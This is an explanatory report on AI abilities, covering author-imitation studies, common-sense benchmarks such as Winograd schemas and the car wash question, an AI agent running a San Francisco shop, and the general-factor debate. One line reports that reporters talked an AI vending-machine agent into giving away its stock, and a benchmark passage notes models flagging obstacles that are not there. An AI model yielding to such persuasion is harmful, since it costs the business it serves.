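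Davis found that, apart from the Shakespeare sonnets, the imitations bore no resemblance to the originals in style. One was just the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, 42 were in four-line stanzas and nearly all had a regular beat, including the imitations of Whitman and Ginsberg, who are famous for long, unrhymed lines. Davis proposed attributing to ChatGPT any poem that is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule is right about 88% of the time for both the real poems and the imitations. The imitations were closer to the originals in mood, roughly as close as a bad poet might get after reading a one-sentence summary of each author.

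*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, a 2026 paper, describes a larger comparison that found the same habits. Walsh and colleagues compared 5,760 GPT poems with 3,874 human ones and found that the GPT poems used rhyme, four-line stanzas and iambic metre more often. The poems in Porter and Machery's study are evidence that GPT-3.5 could not yet imitate a poet, though the study's result is good evidence that casual readers enjoyed its verse.

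### Trained writers against fine-tuned models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a much harder test. They chose 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to imitate them in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers: 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt, taken from a real passage by the author.

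The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each excerpt, and trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into its author's prose. They left out the passages they had based the test on.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. For style they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that was closer to it. For quality they saw only the pair. The results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability $p$, the ratio compares the odds of choosing it with the odds of choosing the human one:

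$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A ratio of 1 is a tie, and a ratio above 1 favours the AI. Because of the square, the ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. A ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI excerpt about 74% of the time.

| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio (AI chosen) | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio (AI chosen) |
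|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| MFA writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

With prompting alone, the experts strongly preferred the human excerpts, while general readers saw no difference in style and slightly preferred the AI excerpts on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts on both style and quality. However, the experts only modestly preferred them on quality, and general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality either before or after fine-tuning.

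*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examines the reasons the judges gave in the same experiment. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity. Experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and the inner lives of characters, so their change of mind is the better evidence that fine-tuning improved more than readability.

Part of the improvement came from removing bad habits. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and clichés were among the features that marked the prompted excerpts as AI-written. The amount an author had written made little difference to the results, and the median cost per author was $81. Such cheap training probably brought out an ability that GPT-4o already had from pretraining, and that chatbot training had obscured, rather than teaching it to write fiction from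 scratch.

The comparison favoured the fine-tuned models in one respect, because they had trained on an author's complete works, while the writers had only 20 samples and whatever they had read before. The writers were also imitating someone else, so a reader who prefers the AI's version of Rushdie to a graduate student's does not necessarily prefer it to Rushdie's own writing. The comparison therefore does not show whether an imitator can exceed the people it learned from. It also included only 30 excerpts from fine-tuned models, one for each author.

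Research from 2026 is consistent with this result but does not repeat the whole experiment. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, published in June, found that fine-tuning raised scores for writing style and narrative voice nearly to the maximum in both English and Dutch, but the scores came from the paper's own evaluation framework, not blind readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. FlowingData (2026), a website about statistics and design, objected that the passages were short and isolated, and expected people to do better than AI on longer ones for now.

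### Imitating ordinary people

Famous authors are in one way easier for a model to imitate, because its pretraining data probably included their books and a great deal of writing about them. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could imitate 400 ordinary people instead. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked them to write that text in the person's style. They then used programs trained to recognise authorship to judge whether the result and the real text had the same author.

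The programs accepted about 95% or more of the imitated news articles and emails, between 50% and 66% of the forum posts, and only about 20% of the blogs. The high rate for news is weak evidence that the models can imitate style, because the programs still accepted over 93% of the articles when the models saw only the summary and no samples, presumably because each journalist covers particular subjects. The samples helped more with emails, raising acceptance from about 85% to 96%, and roughly doubled acceptance for blogs. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made very little difference.

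Newer models have not done much better from prompts. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, picked 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. They showed six models three reviews by each person and asked for a review of a different kind of product. To score the results, they used a network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its style, and measured the distance between lists:

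$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the lists for two texts, and $d$ is 0 when they point in the same direction. Two reviews by the same person were typically 0.20 apart, and two by different people were typically 0.37 apart, so an imitation passed if it was within 0.26 of the real reviews.

GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 2.5% of the time. GPT 5.2's imitations were on average 0.45 from their targets, further than a stranger's reviews would be. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. With the simpler of two prompts, it repeated 743 sentences word for word, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me", while the reviewers' own texts contained 58 repeated sentences. Telling it not to copy hardly helped. Most of the other models instead reused the reviewers' pet phrases less than the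 reviewers did themselves.

These results come from low-effort prompting. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate methods fooled authorship software up to 78% of the time. Neither Gupta and Ishihara nor Wang and colleagues asked people to attempt the same imitations, so these studies don't show whether the models do worse than a person would with three reviews to work from. Wang and colleagues also used no human judges, and software may reject an imitation for reasons no reader would notice.

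### Telling machines from people by style

The programs in these studies use stylometry, the measurement of writing style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, a paper from August 2026, lists traditional measures such as how often a writer uses small words like "the" and "of", how varied the vocabulary is, and which sequences of letters recur. People are much worse than these programs at spotting machine text. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, a study of Japanese texts, describes an earlier experiment in which readers were right about GPT-2 texts 58% of the time but about GPT-3 texts only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

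A program can identify a text's source from very shallow differences. Gupta and Ishihara trained one to sort reviews by source, and it was right about 87% of the time across six models and human writers. Its most useful clues included contractions such as "I've" and "don't". Several of these appear twice in the researchers' list, which suggests the program relied partly on whether the apostrophes were straight or curly.

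AI stories also differ from human ones in their narrative choices. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) took 10,272 published short stories, had a model work out a writing prompt for each, and gave the prompts to five models. The resulting stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Programs that used the wording separated human from AI stories almost perfectly. When Russell and colleagues limited the comparison to narrative choices, such as the order of events and how a character's decisions affect the ending, the programs still scored 93.2% on a measure that weights human and AI stories equally. The AI stories tended to spell out their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while the human ones had more flashbacks and more moral ambiguity.

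*Spoiler Alert*, another 2026 paper, similarly found that stories from the *New Yorker* stayed tense almost to the end, whereas model stories became predictable well before it. But these models were writing in their default style, without an author to imitate. Chatbots learn to answer questions promptly, which is a poor habit for writing mysteries, though the default can change. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, also from 2026, two leading general models scored below 8% on a test of whether an opening chapter leaves its mystery unresolved, while a model trained for fiction scored 32.2%.

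### Surface features or a model of the writer

The best evidence that models contain detailed pictures of individual writers is that they can often recognize who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews that had never been public, all from a 2020 machine learning conference. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, 20% of those by moderately familiar authors, and none of the 91 by authors it rated as unknown. This fits the gap between celebrated authors and Amazon reviewers, because a model can have a detailed picture only of people whose writing was in its training data.

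However, a model that recognises an author has not necessarily learned their style or way of thinking. It may identify a reviewer from their specialism or favourite references. It may also be unable to write like an author it recognises, just as models explain jokes better than they write them.

The experts' verdict on the fine-tuned excerpts is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the surface view, that models only copy vocabulary and punctuation. The excerpts shared little wording with the originals, and the experts were judging voice as well as words. But the models worked from a description of what should happen in each excerpt, so they never had to decide what an author would write about. The two readings disagree most about this part of the author's thinking, and *StoryScope* suggests that models' own choices of this kind are still conventional. The experiments are therefore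 evidence that models can write in an author's voice for about a page, but they leave open whether a model could also supply the author's ideas.

An author with a finished but unpublished book could help settle this. Researchers would fine-tune a model on everything the author had published and ask it for a complete short novel, with no outline. Skilled human imitators would get the same books and task. Editors and scholars who knew the author's work well would then read all the manuscripts, including the real one, without being told who or what wrote each one, and say which was real and which was best. The researchers would have to check the model's novel for copied passages and borrowed plots.

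A second group of experts could read the same manuscripts after someone had rewritten them all in the same plain prose. If the model had learned how the author thinks, the experts would still find the author's kind of plot and characters in its novel, but if it had learned only the author's prose style, its novel would now stand out from the real one. The test would be slow and expensive, since each judge would have to read several books, and it would need repeating with other authors before anyone could generalise from it.

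## What passing tests of common sense shows

A model can learn an author's style from text, but common sense is harder to learn this way. AI researchers use the term for everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes, which people rarely write down because their readers already have it. A recipe, for example, doesn't mention that the cook has to be in the kitchen.

In 1959 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program that would store common-sense knowledge as sentences in formal logic and deduce what to do from them. In one of his examples, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. Given facts such as where the car is and which distances people can walk, the program should conclude that he must walk to the car and drive to the airport. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter enough of these facts by hand. By 2017 its staff had put in more than 1,000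 person-years of work and entered over 20 million rules and assertions, but nobody could hold an ordinary conversation with it.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Around 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge. Its best-known sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Readers take "it" to mean the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", they take it to mean the suitcase, although the grammar is the same. Getting both right seems to require knowing that a thing must be smaller than its container. The test is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis included a similar pair of sentences.

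Levesque used pairs to defeat statistical shortcuts. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what "it" refers to. A rule that ignores the changed word gives the same answer for both sentences, so it's right about exactly one of them and scores 50% on average. For example, choosing the noun nearest to "it" works for "small" and fails for "large". Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by counting which words appear together. This rules out a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

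*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs came to do well on the test. People score about 95%. In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 similar problems. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the best system of 2018 scored 57.1% on the original sentences. Researchers then fine-tuned language models on sentences of the same kind, and scores reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

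Two of the test's designers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped write the 2022 account, and they did not think these systems had acquired common sense. Part of their case is that word associations gave away the answer in 37 of the 273 standard sentences. In one, for instance, the program must decide whether a fallen tree or the roof it crashed through needs to be "repaired", and people repair roofs far more often than trees. But these sentences cannot explain much of the result, because a program that solved all 37 by association and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. Other researchers, whom Kocijan and colleagues cite, also blamed lenient scoring and training data that contained some of the answers. When those researchers corrected for all three problems, scores dropped significantly.

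The designers' main objection would apply even to a test without leaks. They now think they were wrong to assume that because people use common sense to work out what "it" means, a machine would have to do the same. A system might connect sizes and containers well enough to interpret a pronoun, but be unable to use the same facts to plan how to load a van. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student would solve the test, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

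Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test might ask for free-form answers about a long document, or have the system do a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely, which largely answers the objection that they can use their knowledge only to interpret pronouns, though the objection that they use it unreliably holds up better.

### Filtering out the easy questions

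Researchers first responded by building larger tests and removing the clues by machine. For WinoGrande, which Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released in 2019, paid contributors wrote about 44,000 problems modelled on Levesque's. The researchers gave each contributor a random topic from the advice site WikiHow to make the sentences more varied. They then trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the collection and discarded the problems that most of the classifiers solved. They reasoned that a problem a simple program can solve probably contains a clue. People scored 94% on the final version, and the best system at the time scored 79.1%.

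In HellaSwag, which Rowan Zellers and colleagues also released in 2019, the test-taker chooses which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday event. A language model generated the wrong endings. The researchers kept replacing those that a second model identified as machine-written until it could no longer identify the ones that remained. These endings still looked absurd to people. People scored over 95%, while the best systems scored below 48%.

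In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 95.3% on HellaSwag and 87.5% on WinoGrande. Filtering removes only the questions that a particular program can answer, so it makes a test hard for systems of the time but offers little protection against better ones. It also does not improve the quality of the questions. Kocijan and colleagues found that WinoGrande's sentences were often flawed and fell far short of Levesque's standards.

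### SimpleBench

Later tests rely on trick questions instead. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many with a detail that makes the obvious answer wrong. The questions are private, which reduces the risk that models have trained on them. In 2024, the benchmark's page, *Simple Bench*, said that smart high-school students could score over 90% and leading models less than 50%. The team later tested nine people, who averaged 83.7%.

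Models have since caught up. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on SimpleBench in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the table with 76.4% in November 2025. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% in September 2026, above the human average. It lists Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller Google model, at 82.4%.

The three-point lead over people means little by itself. The nine people answered 25 questions each, so even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error on the human average would be about five points either way. The true margin is wider because some people are better at such questions than others. The best person still scores higher than the models. But SimpleBench is no longer a test that ordinary people pass and leading models fail.

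### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that a car needed washing and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four recommended walking, overlooking that the car had to be there too. McCarthy's program was supposed to handle almost exactly this kind of problem.

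Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model whether a user who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to the car wash. On the first try, 11 correctly said to drive. In ten more tries each, only five models were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 were never right. Claude Opus 4.5 came close, suggesting that the user walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it. Perplexity's Sonar said to drive on the first try, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It gave the same argument in all ten later tries but concluded that the user should walk.

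Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, 71.5% said to drive. Careless clicking may explain some of the errors but probably not all of them, because 57% of participants would have had to answer at random. Nobody who chose "walk" believed that a car wash can clean a car that is still at home, so people evidently also fail to apply things they know, at least when they answer quickly.

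These results are from early 2026, and developers have released stronger models since then, including Claude Fable 5.1. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* reported that in a later poll of 35 models, some of them small, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. The question is a poor test of newer models because it became famous and its answer is widely available online.

### Missing knowledge and unapplied knowledge

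A model could fail the car wash question because it lacks the knowledge that the car must be at the car wash, or because it has that knowledge and doesn't use it. The difference matters for the claim that AI will surpass people at most tasks. Developers would have to supply missing knowledge one subject at a time, as Cyc's staff tried to do, but a single improvement in how models use their knowledge could help with thousands of tasks.

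There is good evidence that one model had the knowledge. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an instruction to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering. With only that instruction, all 100 answers were to drive, and each mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. When the instruction was part of a long prompt written for a commercial product, 30% of answers were right with one version of the prompt and none were right with another. The weights were the same throughout, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures.

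A right answer is not proof that a model used the knowledge, however, since it may simply prefer driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore returned to Levesque's idea of pairs, but scored both halves. In one version of a question, an unstated fact rules out the easy option. In the other, a small edit removes that obstacle. Someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, for example, can walk. If $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the more laborious option when it is necessary, and $p_R$ is how often it does so when it isn't, its score is

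$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always says "drive" gets every car wash question right but has an $S$ of zero. Li and colleagues tested ten models on 100 pairs:

| | Chose the laborious option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Score ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
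| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

The human score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only the pairs on which these same raters largely agreed. The best model still matched it. All ten models reported an obstacle that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. The exception was questions that require an object to be at the destination, like the car wash one, where models still often missed the obstacle.

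Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven openly available models preferred walking as the distance to the car wash grew. Six recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car shifted their preference towards driving by about the same amount at every distance, but over short distances the shift was too small to change the recommendation. These models treated a necessity as one consideration among several, which looks more like giving a known fact too little weight than not knowing it.

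Wu, Xue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026). They gave 12 models 1,145 requests for something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, padded with numbers that invite a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. These rates do not show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept questions that fooled a strong model and had software rewrite the rest.

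They then asked four of the models about the impossible step without the plan and the numbers, and the models got over 90% of the retested failures right. But the retest covered only cases in which the model had pointed out the problem and then gone along with the request anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 13% of the questions. On another 41%, it did the whole calculation without objecting, and in those cases it might have lacked the knowledge.

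Wu and colleagues also found that telling models to check whether a task was possible greatly reduced the failures. Since every task in their test was impossible, a model could have improved just by becoming more likely to call any task impossible. Li and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-5.4, where a prompt raised accuracy by nine points on questions with a hidden obstacle but did not make the model better at distinguishing the two halves of a pair.

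To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask three questions about each fact, in separate conversations so that one answer can't influence the next. They would ask whether a car wash can clean a car that is at home, then the walk-or-drive question, then the gift card version. A model that gets the first question wrong lacks the knowledge. If it gets that question right, answering "walk" to both of the others means it has the knowledge but doesn't apply it, while answering "drive" to both means it is applying a habit. Researchers would need to repeat each question many times, because the same model can give different answers, and also ask people the same questions.

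### A shop run by an AI agent

People at work often have to notice problems that a test would already have stated as questions. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that Luna had $100,000, access to the bank account, email and security cameras, and the power to order stock, set prices and hire staff.

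The shop's balance had fallen by roughly $38,000 to $40,000. Andon Labs publishes the accounts on its website and on screens in the shop. According to Schäfer, just under $62,000 of the original money was left, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who saw about $60,000 on the screens. In September, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) said the shop had lost $62,000 in four months, which seems to be a misreading of the remaining balance.

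The true loss could still be larger. The shop took in about $25,000, so a $38,000 fall in its balance means it spent about $63,000. The AI computation cost $26,000, more than the shop's revenue, which would leave $37,000 for everything else. That seems too little to cover four months of rent, wages and stock on an expensive street, so the published balance may leave some costs out. The result is also hard to interpret because no human manager ran a similar shop for comparison, and Andon Labs' founders had not expected the shop to make much money.

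Luna's individual mistakes are more informative. SFist (2026) reported that it had the shop ready for opening day but had not scheduled any staff. Its plan was for customers to ask for each price by telephone instead of reading price tags, but the staff ignored this and labelled the goods themselves. It priced a book at $48 although the cover had a $25 sticker. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up.

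Luna ran at first on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model whose car wash answers depended so heavily on the prompt. If asked whether a shop can open without staff, it would almost certainly have said no, but nobody asked, so the opening-day mistake looks like a failure to apply what it knew. The coaster failure was different because it involved vision and an inability to learn from correction. Luna's handling of a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts was also a different kind of failure. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. Common sense would not have helped, since the policy was particular to the shop and Luna needed a reliable record of it.

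The staff also make Luna's judgement look better than it is. One clerk, Felix Carson, sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back, because that would leave the shop floor unattended. He called Luna a "decent manager" who is flexible about time off, but said it was almost as if he were running the shop and the AI had a checklist. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that when Luna decided to dismiss the late worker, people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

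Simpler businesses have gone better. In 2025 Anthropic had an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office, with poor results. By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson considered that business boringly good, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Andon Labs has a commercial interest in such progress. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* had meanwhile talked another of the company's machines into giving away the stock.

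### Where the failures are now

AI models have improved greatly over a decade on fixed common-sense questions, from near chance at resolving pronouns in 2016 to the human average on SimpleBench in 2026. The remaining failures are now mostly in requests where an unstated requirement competes with a more noticeable detail, and in long-running work where the agent has to raise the question itself. Evidence from spring 2026 suggests that many of these failures happen because models don't apply knowledge they have.

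It is harder to say how fast the total number of failures is falling, because researchers look for new ones as soon as the old ones disappear. A random sample of real requests, answered by both people and models, would give a fairer failure rate than tests built from questions that current models get wrong. For agents like Luna, researchers could count how often the staff had to step in, then have a newer model run the same shop and count again.

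## Whether AI has one general ability or many separate ones

Luna, the agent that ran the shop in San Francisco, could set prices and write a lateness policy, but it had no staff scheduled for opening day. People who can do some of these tasks can usually do the others. If a single ability underlies most tasks for AI, a model that gets better at mathematics should also get better at law, jokes and shopkeeping. Developers could then get AI to do most human work by improving that one ability. If the abilities are separate, each task needs its own data and training, and success at mathematics is little evidence that AI will soon manage a shop well.

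DeepSeek's model got better at explaining cartoons after training on mathematics and science, which is one sign of a shared ability. Most of the other evidence comes from statistical analysis of many models' scores on many tests.

### The general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, contributed to all the scores. A general factor is a single number for each person or AI system that accounts for much of the variation in scores on many tests. In people, it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of that variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

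The calculation starts from the correlations between tests. Suppose there are three tests, and every pair has a correlation of 0.8:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the three scores that captures the most variation. Here the three weights are equal, because every pair of tests has the same correlation. The variation this sum captures is the largest eigenvalue of $R$, which is $1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$. The total variation is 3, one unit for each test, so the first component captures $2.6/3$, or about 87%, of it. The other two components capture under 7% each.

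For $k$ tests that all correlate at $r$, with $r$ at zero or above, the share is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

Even if three tests were unrelated, the first principal component would still account for a third of the variation in scores, so the share it explains means little unless the number of tests is known. Factor analysis, a closely related method, first sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one test.

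A general factor can reflect many abilities rather than one. Soon after Spearman, Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests will correlate if each draws on many small abilities and some of those abilities are shared between tests. For instance, a history exam and a physics exam both require reading the question. Psychologists still disagree about which account is right for people.

### What studies of language models have found

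*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed the scores of 77 language models that had been pretrained but not trained further. The tests covered knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and a few other skills. A single principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three explained about 97%. Within each family of models, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The researchers also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5 and their scores on ordinary tests. This was good evidence that ability on simple questions carries over to longer tasks, at least for the agents of the time.

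Later studies also found a large general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. If mathematics and coding were unrelated skills, the 0.68 figure should be much lower.

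The number of factors depends on which tests and models a researcher includes. An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another researcher found one. The *ADELE technical blog* uses this conflict to argue that factor analysis needs tests covering nearly every relevant aspect of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and the right set for AI may be different.

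Krakauer used four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming to test whether the general factor was changing over time. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation. Among four models released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length, it accounted for only 64%. Krakauer suggests that the general factor was splitting, with some models better at long reasoning and others at recall. That may be true, but four models are far too few to show it, because even random scores for four models on four tests would put roughly 60% of the variation in the first component.

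### One capability score for every model

If one number accounts for so much, researchers can try to score every model on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to compare models that had never taken the same tests. No single benchmark covers both GPT-2 and current models, because GPT-2 would get nothing right on the hardest mathematics benchmarks and current models would get nearly everything right on the tests that suited GPT-2.

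Their method gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Since many sets of values would fit equally well, Ho and colleagues fixed the common-sense test WinoGrande at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

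On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Even if capability rises steadily at this rate, a benchmark can go from nearly impossible to nearly saturated in two years. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, a best model with a capability of 1.45 would score 10%. The best model would score 50% a year later and 90% a year after that.

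The rise may not have been steady. When Ho and colleagues let the rate change once, the best fit was 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. But their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated histories that had none.

Their formula assumes that a single number can describe a model. They say this is not literally true, but the formula works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for about 81% of the variation, on average. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI also warns that a model can be excellent at one thing and still get a low overall score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a version of the scale that it keeps up to date.

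The scale also depends on which benchmarks exist. These lean towards mathematics and reasoning and cover only a small part of economically useful work. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence without any change in the models.

A single capability scale is useful for comparing AI models with each other, but people do not fit on it. In 2024, ordinary adults scored about twice as high as o1-preview on SimpleBench, but few of them could have answered even one question on Humanity's Last Exam, where o1 scored 8%. No single number could rank those adults above the models on the first test and below them on the second. The scale therefore cannot be used to predict when AI will surpass people.

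### The objection from size and date

The main objection to the general factor is that scores could rise together even if the abilities were unrelated, because newer and larger models are better at almost everything. Similarly, among children aged 4 to 14, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Among children of the same age, the correlation nearly disappears.

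A partial correlation removes the influence of a third quantity, such as release date:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose scores on tests $x$ and $y$ correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.9 with the release date $z$. The partial correlation between the tests, controlling for release date, is then $-0.01/0.19$, or about $-0.05$, so almost no correlation remains. If each test correlates with the date at only 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.61, so most of the correlation remains.

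Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested the part of the objection that concerns model size, using scores from a public leaderboard of open models. The scores covered 19 kinds of puzzle, such as tracking shuffled objects and recognising sarcasm, and the average correlation between scores on different kinds was 0.64. When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48. If every pair of the 19 correlated at that level, the first component would still account for about half of the remaining variation.

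Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but not most of it. But the correction for size was incomplete, because Kearns measured size only by the number of weights. A model trained a year later on more and better data can be much stronger at the same size, so part of the remaining correlation probably comes from differences in training date and data.

Kearns also reports that one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation explained by all the factors, but that a new statistical model, which takes the size of the AI models into account, found two main factors instead, with 41% and 36%. But the new statistical model also stretches scores near 0% and 100%, and stretching them without accounting for size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The change from one dominant factor to two is therefore not evidence that the original factor was only size.

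Even after a perfect correction for size and date, scores on different benchmarks could still rise together because companies want to sell models that do everything and so work on many abilities at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers demand it. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

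In Epoch AI's data, the first component, the general factor, accounted for about half the variation. The second was barely distinguishable from noise, but it separated models that were good at working as agents and poor at vision and advanced mathematics from the rest. The five models that best fitted this description were all versions of Claude, which Anthropic had deliberately trained for coding. That training did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics, which is mild evidence for the contingent world.

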